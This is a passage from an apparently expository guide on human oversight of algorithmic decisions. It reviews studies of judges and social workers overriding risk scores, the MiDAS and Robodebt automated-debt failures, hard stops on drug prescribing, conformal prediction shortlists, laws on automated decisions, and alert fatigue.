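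Elections can have a similar effect in the other direction. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, though defendants' misconduct hardly changed. A service may therefore allow overrides that reviewers feel unable to make, and an override rate near zero can mean the review is only nominal.

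### What a good override requires

An override improves a decision when the reviewer has relevant information that the model lacks and gives it roughly the right weight. A judge may know that a defendant has threatened a witness, but if the local football team's loss at the weekend also affects the decision, it can cancel the benefit of that knowledge.

A judge's release decisions should at least be better than random choice. If a judge releases 83% of defendants, those released should behave better than 83% chosen by lottery. A judge who fails this test would do better to ignore the extra information.

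Some overrides reflect how much risk the reviewer will accept rather than what the reviewer knows about the case. Two judges may agree with the algorithm's ranking of defendants by risk, but one may be willing to accept more risk than the other. If most overrides go in the same direction for this reason, the service should consider moving the model's threshold, because correcting case by case makes the outcome of similar cases depend on who is on duty.

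### Why outcomes mislead when some never occur

Comparing outcomes in overridden and accepted cases is not a valid test of overrides when the decision determines whether an outcome can occur at all. In bail, the usual measure is misconduct, meaning that the defendant misses a court date or gets arrested again before the case ends. If a judge overrides a recommendation to release someone, that person stays in jail, so nobody learns whether the algorithm was right.

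Overrides towards release produce outcomes that can be observed, but these are easy to misread. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, defendants released against a detention recommendation were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than those released in line with the algorithm. This difference does not show that the overrides were mistakes, because the algorithm had already placed the defendants it recommended detaining in the riskiest group.

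Suppose the algorithm recommends detaining 200 people, 30% of whom would commit misconduct if released. A judge releases 100 of them, and 25% commit misconduct, which looks bad if the rate among low-risk defendants is 13%. But the judge picked the safer half, because 35% of the other 100 would have committed misconduct. An evaluator can't see this without knowing what the people who stayed in jail would have done if released.

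Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

ΔM = misconduct rate among those the judge releases − misconduct rate if the algorithm released the same share

A positive ΔM means that the judge's overrides make decisions less accurate. Holding the release rate fixed removes differences that come only from leniency. The second term is hard to estimate because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and no one can observe whether they would have committed misconduct. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assumed that all or none of the detained defendants would have done so.

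Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by using the court's shift schedule. The shift determined which judge heard a case, so judges working comparable shifts saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone. For example, if judges who release 80% of a group see misconduct in 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%, extending the line to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group, including the people most judges detain. They repeated this calculation for different risk-score cutoffs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

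### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

The study covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm is a simple points system, but it predicts nearly as accurately as a more complex machine-learning model. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

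At the judges' existing release rates, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and that 69% did worse than a lottery. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14.1 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges. The paper's main result, the comparison with the algorithm, is unchanged in the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies*.

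The judges detained 17% of defendants. The misconduct rate among those they released was 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. The difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the judges were detaining the riskier defendants.

The 10% who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others. They did not differ noticeably in years of experience, political affiliation or whether they had a law degree, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Both groups used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, so the difference seems to come from how they used information the algorithm did not have.

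The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address and too little on the aggravating factors that pretrial officers had noted. After hearing a case in which a defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable change in misconduct. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race.

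When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated social cost, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. This weighting allows for the possibility that these judges had a different goal, such as preventing the most serious crimes. The result depends more on extending the line to a 100% release rate. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, at least 87% did worse.

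### One lenient judge and many harsh ones

A randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, supports a more favourable view of human judgement. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores defendants using their age and eight facts about their criminal history. A formula set by the county turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or release without payment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests in which a random draw determined whether the judge saw the PSA.

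The researchers could not see what defendants given cash bail would have done if released without payment. But because of the randomisation, both groups should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble. If the judge released fewer of these people in one group, the judge must have imposed unnecessary cash bail on correspondingly more of them. The researchers could therefore measure the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total number of errors in either.

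The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and in 69.9% without it. The share of defendants given cash bail barely changed, at 25.6% and 25.2%, and the judge's error rate did not change significantly.

The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, much more often than the judge imposed it. If the court had followed every recommendation, more defendants would have had to post cash bail unnecessarily. For violent crime, leaving the decision to the judge alone was better than following the PSA if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits such a crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds, it was unclear from the data which was better. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and present the results mainly as an illustration of their method. The experiment evaluated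 only one judge.

The judge's advantage over the PSA in Ben-Michael and colleagues' study is compatible with the finding that most judges rank defendants worse than an algorithm does. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at equal release rates, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the PSA at the county's own threshold, which was harsher than the judge's. A more lenient threshold might have removed much of the judge's advantage.

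Judges in Utah mostly disagreed with the same tool in the opposite direction, towards cash bail. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges who had not seen the PSA set cash bail against its recommendation of release in 52.7% of all their cases, compared with 46.1% for judges who had seen it. In each group, judges disagreed towards release in only about 5% of cases.

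A rule that allowed overrides only to impose cash bail would therefore have blocked most of the judge's disagreements in Dane County and imposed cash bail on people the judge wanted to release. In Utah, it would have left nearly all of the overrides in place.

Whether seeing the PSA improved judges' decisions in Utah depends on how one weighs the possible harms. The more harm one attributes to cash bail itself, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA. Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do after release, not how much cash bail would change that. Cash bail may prevent a crime by one high-risk defendant and make no difference to another with the same score. A judge who can tell such defendants apart has a sound reason to depart from the score, even if it is accurate.

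### Wrong risk scores at a child-protection hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a model that scores each report from 1 to 20 using administrative records. If the model predicted a very high risk that the authorities would remove a child from home, the software labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". Workers could still decline to investigate these reports if a supervisor approved. In most other cases, they could overrule the model without approval.

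A technical fault then caused some database queries to return zeros, so the software displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. They excluded reports that the law required workers to investigate, which left 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

The workers took the model into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among those that warranted the mandatory label. They also often overrode wrong scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators later opened cases for more than half of the families in the group with higher correct scores and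 for 15% in the other group, which suggests that the workers had good reason to act.

Workers were less successful when the fault overstated the risk. They investigated 57% of the reports that wrongly carried the mandatory label, compared with 66% of all reports with the label, so they rejected many true warnings as well as false ones. The need for a supervisor's approval may have kept workers from rejecting some false warnings, although the study can't separate its effect from that of the high score.

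De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the workers' access to the original records, which still contained the correct information, and their experience of making these decisions without a score. The results do not show that workers noticed the fault, because someone who ignored the score and listened carefully to the caller would also have investigated more of the underestimated cases. The study also measured correctness against the model's repaired score rather than what happened to the children. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the findings are weaker evidence of how workers would handle large errors.

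### A field experiment with full discretion

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, measured children's health directly in a randomised trial of 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers reviewed each report and had to decide unanimously whether to investigate. For a random half of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the risk of removal from home within two years. Staff could ignore the score without giving a reason. They recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

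The researchers used hospital records to measure outcomes both for children whom the teams investigated and for those whom they did not. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries (p = 0.068). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, runs from 43% fewer admissions to 2% more. These children also scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment (p = 0.046). The share of them in the most harmed 1% was 60% lower, although the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance.

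The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families or favour those with high scores. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score and in 6% when it had not. The children whom teams chose not to investigate also had fewer harm-related hospital visits later.

The score summarised a family's history but took no account of the current allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that it saved the teams from searching through records and left them more time to consider what had changed. Notes from teams with the score mentioned custody, siblings and the timing of events more often. The gains came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the team had written that something was unclear.

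The trial compared teams with and without a score, and both groups had full discretion. Grimon and Mills estimated how the model would have done alone by assuming that it chose the 30% of children with the highest scores for investigation. They also made assumptions that favoured the model, for example that children whom only the workers would have investigated would have been no worse off without a visit. The teams with the score still did slightly better than the model alone, although the difference could be due to chance.

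The researchers also considered requiring an investigation for the highest scores. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool, and only about 0.1 above when they had it. A strict rule might have helped teams that could not see the scores, but it would have added little once they could.

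### Why discretion worked better for the social workers

These settings differ most clearly in what the reviewers knew. Social workers had the details of the current allegation, which the Colorado model lacked. The bail judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues generally decided from a report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The report contained a few facts that the algorithm did not use, but the judges had little chance to learn anything more.

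The settings also differ in how closely the model's prediction matched the purpose of the decision. The law required those bail judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, and the algorithm predicted misconduct directly. In Colorado, the model predicted removal from home, but the teams had to decide whether another visit would help. Among children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year. A team that declined to send another investigator may have accepted the prediction and still made a sensible choice.

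Group discussion might also have helped, since in a team of five the other four can object to one member's odd view. The evidence for this is thin, as Grimon and Mills found no clear difference in harm between larger and smaller teams. None of these studies randomly assigned reviewers to different override rules, so the explanations for the contrast remain tentative.

### Unequal treatment through overrides

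Overrides can lead to unequal treatment even when the model's recommendations would not. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe earlier research on bail in which judges overrode a risk-assessment tool's low- and moderate-risk recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more closely. Both patterns widened the racial gap in detention after the tool's introduction.

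Whether a defendant was released also depended partly on which judge was on duty. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, after adjusting for when they worked. Only about a third of the judges produced a smaller gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct than the algorithm would have. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so accuracy and equal treatment conflicted less than one might expect.

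Removing discretion can also widen disparities. In Dane County, relying on the PSA alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. In Colorado, relying on the score alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families than workers chose without it, with no evidence that this would have reduced harm to those children any further.

Showing reviewers a score can widen or narrow disparities even when they keep their discretion. Without the Colorado tool, Black children with below-average risk scores were about 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were comparable. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis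 of the Dane County trial by Imai, Jiang and colleagues, found signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards high-risk men, but found no substantial effect on racial differences.

To detect whether reviewers treat groups differently, a service should compare override rates between groups for cases with the same recommendation and similar scores, counting overrides in each direction separately. Two groups can have the same overall rate but be treated very differently, for example if reviewers override 15% of outputs for each group, but mostly towards release for one and towards detention for the other.

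### Giving override rights selectively

If a tenth of judges improve on the algorithm, a court might want to let only those judges overrule it. Judges' performance persists to some extent. In the bail study, when the first half of a judge's cases predicted that the judge would do one percentage point worse than the algorithm, the judge did about 0.7 points worse in the second half. But Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify individual judges reliably.

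Withdrawing override rights after a few visible failures would mostly penalize judges for bad luck. With a misconduct rate of 15%, a court needs about 850 outcomes to estimate one judge's rate to within 2.4 percentage points, the average gap between the judges and the algorithm. The judges in the study averaged about 500 released defendants each over three and a half years. At that pace, assessing one judge's skill would take nearly six years, and the algorithm or the cases might have changed by then.

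A service has more data on case types than on individual reviewers, because it can pool all its reviewers' decisions. It can begin by allowing overrides in cases where reviewers routinely have relevant information that the model lacks, such as a new allegation or a recent change in the family's circumstances. Where reviewers see little beyond the model's inputs, it can require a second signature, or remove the override if evidence shows that their changes make decisions worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the Dane County data to look for cases in which the judge should follow the PSA, and found them only among defendants with high scores on nearly every measure. Even in the most favourable version, selective use of the PSA reduced errors by only about one percentage point, so finely tuned rules may not be worth their complexity.

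When the stakes are low enough, a service can test a rule by letting a random half of proposed overrides take effect and comparing the results with the other half, where the model's output stands. This could work for stock orders or for choosing which benefit claims to check, but few courts would allow random assignment to decide whether someone goes to jail.

Any restriction on overrides also needs an exception for faulty inputs. If Allegheny County had made its workers follow the displayed scores, they could not have acted on the reports whose risk the fault had understated. A reviewer who finds that a record used for the score is missing or wrong should be able to set the score aside at once, even in case types where the service otherwise allows no overrides.

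## Restricting the actions that may follow from an output

Override rules can't help when the model and the reviewer are both wrong about the same case. In the earlier example, reviewers who catch half of the model's 600 errors let the other 300 take effect. A service can still limit the damage from those 300 by blocking some actions, delaying others, or starting with a step it can undo.

In the harm formula, such limits lower a, the average harm from an uncaught model error, without changing the error rates. Suppose a benefits agency sends a letter asking for an explanation instead of imposing an immediate penalty, and a falls from ten units to four. Total harm at the starting point drops from 3,188 units to 1,388, whereas halving the model's error rate reduced it only to 1,694. The limit also delays correct penalties. Since it prevents 1,800 units of harm over 10,000 cases, it is worthwhile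 if the extra delay causes less than 0.18 units of harm per case.

### Matching the limit to the action

| Limit | Example | Where it fits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | Prescribing software refuses a dangerous pair of drugs | Severe harm that is hard to reverse, with few legitimate exceptions | The rare patient who needs both drugs has to wait |
| Permitted range | A shop's system accepts orders up to twice last month's sales | Errors of size, such as an extra zero | Smaller errors pass, and real surges in demand wait for approval |
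| No automatic adverse decision | Software may approve a claim, but only a person may refuse it | A wrong refusal is much worse than a wrong approval | Staff time, and more wrong approvals |
| Required extra evidence | An agency must obtain weekly pay records before alleging fraud | The output uses a stand-in for what the decision is really about | Some evidence is slow to arrive or never does |
| Waiting period | A benefit cut takes effect after 28 days | The person affected can spot the mistake and reply | Correct cuts come late |
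| Reversible first step | A suspicious mammogram leads to an ultrasound before any surgery | A cheap step can separate true cases from false alarms | Everyone flagged goes through the extra step |

The choice of restriction depends on how severe a wrong action would be and whether anyone could reverse it in time. An oversized stock order is usually minor and reversible, so a permitted range with a soft stop may be enough. A fraud penalty can leave someone without rent money long before a refund arrives, which justifies requiring extra evidence and a waiting period. Surgery is irreversible, so it should require evidence that does not come from the model.

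The harm from not acting matters just as much. Let q be the share of blocked actions that would have been wrong, L the harm each of those would have caused, and W the harm from blocking an action that someone needed. A hard stop reduces harm if:

q·L > (1 − q)·W

If 95% of the blocked actions are wrong, the restriction is worthwhile unless blocking a needed action is at least 19 times as bad as allowing a wrong one. If only 60% are wrong, the threshold is 1.5 times. A waiting period in an emergency department would not be worthwhile for most treatments, because delaying a needed treatment there is so harmful.

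### A near-hard stop on two drugs

The best-known trial of a hard stop in medicine tested a fixed rule, not a machine-learning model. The rule concerned prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania, who led the trial, called this one of the very few drug interactions shown to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

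Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres to a near-hard-stop alert or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The near-hard stop blocked the second of two drugs unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the near-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

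The trial began in August 2006 and ended early, in February 2007, because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine says none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the block "actually hurt people".

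At the control group's rate, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders without the block, so the block stopped about 85 more, or about 21 for each delayed treatment. The block therefore reduced harm only if a delay caused, on average, less than about 21 times the harm that stopping an order prevented. The trial can't settle this because its primary outcome was what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled. The true ratio could also be very different, since there were only four delays.

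The ethics board at first rejected the study because the block seemed so obviously effective that withholding it from the control group would be unethical, but the same board later stopped the trial. The hospitals dropped the block and kept their usual practice, in which a pharmacist calls a doctor who orders both drugs. About 300 patients a year still received the combination, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. A call lowers W, because a doctor with an urgent case can explain it to the pharmacist, but it also stops far fewer orders than the block. During the trial, only 13.5% of alerts succeeded under the usual practice.

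A model's score is usually a weaker basis for a hard stop than this rule was. The rule detected a known interaction between two named drugs, while a model may flag a prescription because it resembles past mistakes. If many of the model's flags are false, q is lower and the block delays more patients for each error it prevents. A service could reserve hard stops for a short list of actions that are almost never right and let the model's score trigger a call or a second review.

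### Fraud findings from averaged wages

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The system had decided 40,195 of them by itself, and the agency reversed 85% of those, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The system had started the other 22,589 and then referred them to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported a higher reversal rate of 93% from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

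The two groups of cases may have differed from the beginning, so the 41-point gap does not measure what the investigators achieved. If 85% of the initial accusations in both groups had been false, the investigators would have had to drop about 86% of the false ones, and none of the true ones, to reach 44%. Such a high catch rate seems unlikely, so the mix of cases probably explains part of the gap.

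Most of the reversals involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Wage records can show an overpayment, but they contain little evidence of intent. In other cases, the agency had spread a quarter's wages evenly over every week of the quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the seven weeks without work.

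Investigators did not reliably catch this second error. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, covers 14,454 of the cases that involved staff. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them, and 72% of those reversals were due to averaged wages. Averaging was the agency's own practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so an investigator who followed the rules would have repeated the error.

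Other limits could have stopped some of these findings. In 15% of the reversals, the agency learned something new by contacting the claimant, which it could have done before making an accusation. In another 7.5%, the relevant information arrived after the decision, so a waiting period might have been enough. Requiring weekly pay records would have avoided the averaging, but the agency notes that employers were often reluctant to provide them, so it would have had to drop some true cases for lack of proof.

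Michigan stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and only trained staff may now make them. The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017. The 44% reversal rate suggests that banning automatic adverse decisions is useful but not enough without a rule about evidence.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with a longer averaging period. From 2015, the Department of Human Services used it to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on averaged income, a method that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found to be neither accurate nor lawful. If someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and then claimed benefits for the other half, averaging made it look as if they had $500 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits.

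Compliance officers were responsible for investigating such discrepancies. In the scheme's first phase, the Online Compliance Intervention, the commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Recipients had to prove they had not misreported their income. The commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

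APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, reports that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, when the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. The Australian Government's response to the commission lists 220,439 reviews in the first phase, before 2017, and 928,751 in two later phases, so about four-fifths of the reviews took place after the criticism had become widespread. Besides a limit on single decisions, the scheme needed a rule that paused all new debts once complaints or reversals passed a set level.

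Both systems relied largely on fixed rules and data matching, so they provide little evidence about the accuracy of machine-learning models. They do show how much harm can follow when an agency accuses people solely because of a discrepancy in its records. A better model might wrongly flag fewer people, but wage records alone would still give it almost no information about intent. The limits that would have helped, such as asking for payslips first, would work the same way whatever software produced the flag.

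A model's errors may be harder to notice than those of a bad rule. A careful check of 20 randomly chosen automatic findings from Michigan would have reversed about 17. If a model is wrong 6% of the time, a random sample of 20 outputs contains at most one error about two-thirds of the time. A service that uses such a model may take much longer to discover a problem, so it is more important to limit the damage from each wrong action in the meantime.

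### Letting the reviewer choose from a short list

A service can also restrict the reviewer's options before they decide by removing the answers that the model rates as unlikely. The reviewer must then pick one of the rest. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed this design, using conformal prediction to select the answers that remain.

The method needs calibration cases with known answers. Suppose there are 120. For each one, the service subtracts the model's score for the right answer from one, so a large number means that the model gave the right answer a low score. It sorts the 120 numbers from smallest to largest. To get a list that contains the right answer 90% of the time, it takes the 109th number (90% of 121, rounded up). If that number is 0.93, then for each new case the software keeps every answer with a score of at least 7%.

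The share of cases in which the list contains the right answer is its coverage. With enough calibration cases, coverage is very likely to be close to the chosen level, however good or bad the model is. A poor model simply produces longer lists. The reviewer's accuracy is then:

accuracy = coverage × share of covered cases in which the reviewer picks the right answer

A longer list is more likely to contain the correct answer but makes the choice harder. If the list contains the correct answer in 90% of cases, a reviewer who must choose from it cannot be right more than 90% of the time.

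*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports an experiment in which 2,751 online participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, using a list of possible answers from a decision support system. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. In the strict version, participants had to choose from the list. In the lenient version, they could also pick "Other" and give an answer that was not on it. The strict version was more accurate at every competitive list length, so allowing answers outside the list led to more wrong answers than right ones.

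This fits the earlier evidence on override rights, since the participants saw the same photographs as the model and had no extra information to justify choosing an answer outside the list. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found in its experiments that people can also benefit from such lists when they are free to ignore them.

A service can find the best list length by trying several and comparing the results. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduce the number of trials by assuming that a person who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it, so one answer provides information about many lengths. No experiment can confirm this assumption for an individual decision, because nobody can make the same decision afresh with two lists. On average, though, participants were more accurate with shorter lists that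 contained the right answer, except on very easy images.

The approach also works for a series of actions. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,600 people played a game where they put out a forest fire one tile at a time. An AI agent scored every burning tile, and the software let players choose only among tiles with scores close to the best. At the best setting, players scored 29.65% better than people who could choose any tile and 2.31% better than the agent alone, on a measure that penalises every tile that catches fire. These figures imply that the agent alone did about 28% better than unaided people, so nearly all of the gain came from the agent. The players' choices added a small but statistically significant improvement. The game is simpler than real firefighting, in which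 a fire service would also have to weigh lives and houses.

### Who loses when software removes an option

A strict list can raise average accuracy and still harm some people. If the list omits the right diagnosis, a doctor who would have found it unaided can no longer choose it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this counterfactual harm and shows how to cap its frequency.

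Suppose doctors diagnose 1,000 past cases without help and are right in 760. The researchers generate a list for each case and find that 50 lists omit the right answer, including 20 for cases the doctors had diagnosed correctly. If a shorter list never leads a doctor to reject a right answer that is still on it, the harm rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. A service can calculate this rate before it requires anyone to use the lists.

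A weaker assumption, which experiments can test, is that shorter lists containing the right answer do not lower accuracy on average. Some doctors might then do worse with a list, but no more often than others do better. Doctors can improve only on the 210 cases that they got wrong and whose lists contain the right answer, so the harm rate could be anywhere between 2% and 23%. This range is too wide to be useful in the example, so the method's practical value depends heavily on the stronger assumption, which nobody can verify. Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm using real human predictions from two studies.

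The coverage guarantee shares the weaknesses of the CARE system's overall error limit. Lists can reach 95% coverage and still regularly omit a rare but dangerous disease, and the guarantee may fail after an equipment upgrade. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals is unclear. A hospital that uses a strict list could always include every diagnosis that would be disastrous to miss, whatever its score, but this would make the lists longer.

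### What the law requires

Several laws now require human involvement in automated decisions, but they differ in where it must come and how much they specify.

| Law | What the workflow must include | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system must let people understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it | Whether a person reviews each output, when they see it, and how many errors they should catch |
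| GDPR, Article 22 | With some exceptions, no solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person | How much a reviewer must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other qualified clinician must decide whether care is medically necessary | How long the clinician spends, and whether they see the software's output first |
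| Arizona HB 2175 | An insurer's medical director must individually review denials based on medical necessity | How anyone would check that the director's judgement was independent |

Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The law firm Cuatrecasas writes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14.

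Article 14 mostly sets out what people must be able to do rather than what they must do in each case. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The clearest limit on action in Article 14 applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police, migration and border uses.

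The Act's recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people. Systems like Robodebt and MiDAS might therefore fall outside Article 14, despite their severe effects. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to automated processing of personal data by any method, so it does not have this gap.

Article 22 allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Such a right may protect few people in practice. In Michigan, appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total, yet the agency later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. Review before the decision takes effect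 also protects people who don't know how to appeal or can't afford to.

In case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. SCHUFA, the German credit agency that produced the scores, had argued that it only calculated them and that the banks made the decisions. Under the ruling, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having another company act on its scores. The court set no figure for "strongly", but a lender that refuses nearly every applicant with a low score would struggle to argue that the score was only advice.

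The two American laws apply to health insurers and are more specific about the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Because the ban covers delays, software that sends doubtful requests to a slow queue could break the law without refusing anything. The clinician who decides must consider the patient's history and circumstances and the requesting doctor's recommendation. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires the medical director to exercise independent judgement and not to rely solely on recommendations from any other source, including a model or a colleague.

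Both laws let insurers approve care automatically, which makes sense if a wrong refusal harms the patient more than a wrong approval harms the insurer. Neither law sets a minimum review time per case or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an insurer could comply while reviewing cases only nominally. To make the review effective, an insurer could hide the software's recommendation until the clinician has recorded a first judgement, and require the clinician to cite the part of the patient's record that supports a denial.

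## Making sure warnings are acted on

Limits on actions can stop a harmful step, but they can't help a patient who needs a treatment that nobody starts. Many decision-support systems exist to prompt such treatment. They check records in the background and warn staff when a patient seems to be getting worse or a prescription looks wrong.

Designers of software that warns of slowly developing breathing failure in hospital ward patients have to decide how early to raise the alarm, how serious it should look, who receives it, what that person must do, and whom to tell next if nobody responds. Someone also has to check that the patient got treatment. A warning can fail at any of these steps and, as in the food-benefit simulation, the success rates multiply. A model that flags 90% of the patients in danger helps only 18% of them if staff act on a fifth of its warnings.

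### How extra warnings can help fewer patients

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after too many unhelpful ones. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) attributes it partly to false alarms from NEWS2, a widely used score that combines vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate.

Suppose 100 patients deteriorate on a hospital's wards in a month. With a strict threshold, the software flags 70 of them and raises 280 false alarms. Staff respond promptly to 80% of all alerts, so they reach 56 of the patients. With a lenient threshold, it flags 90 patients but raises 1,710 false alarms. Staff then get 1,800 alerts instead of 350, and only one in 20 is true. If they respond promptly to 40% of them, they reach 36 patients. The lenient threshold has higher sensitivity, but staff reach fewer patients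 with it unless they respond to more than about 62% of the alerts.

A better model can reduce this burden. *MultiCardioNet* cites a review of six studies that compared older points-based scores with scores from statistical or machine-learning models. Staff had to check 7.1 alerts to find one true case of deterioration with the older scores and 4.9 with the newer ones, or about 220 fewer unnecessary checks for every 100 true cases.

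Staff may also ignore a warning that comes after they have committed to a plan, as the developers of a tool for Kenyan clinics found.

### From a button to a background check

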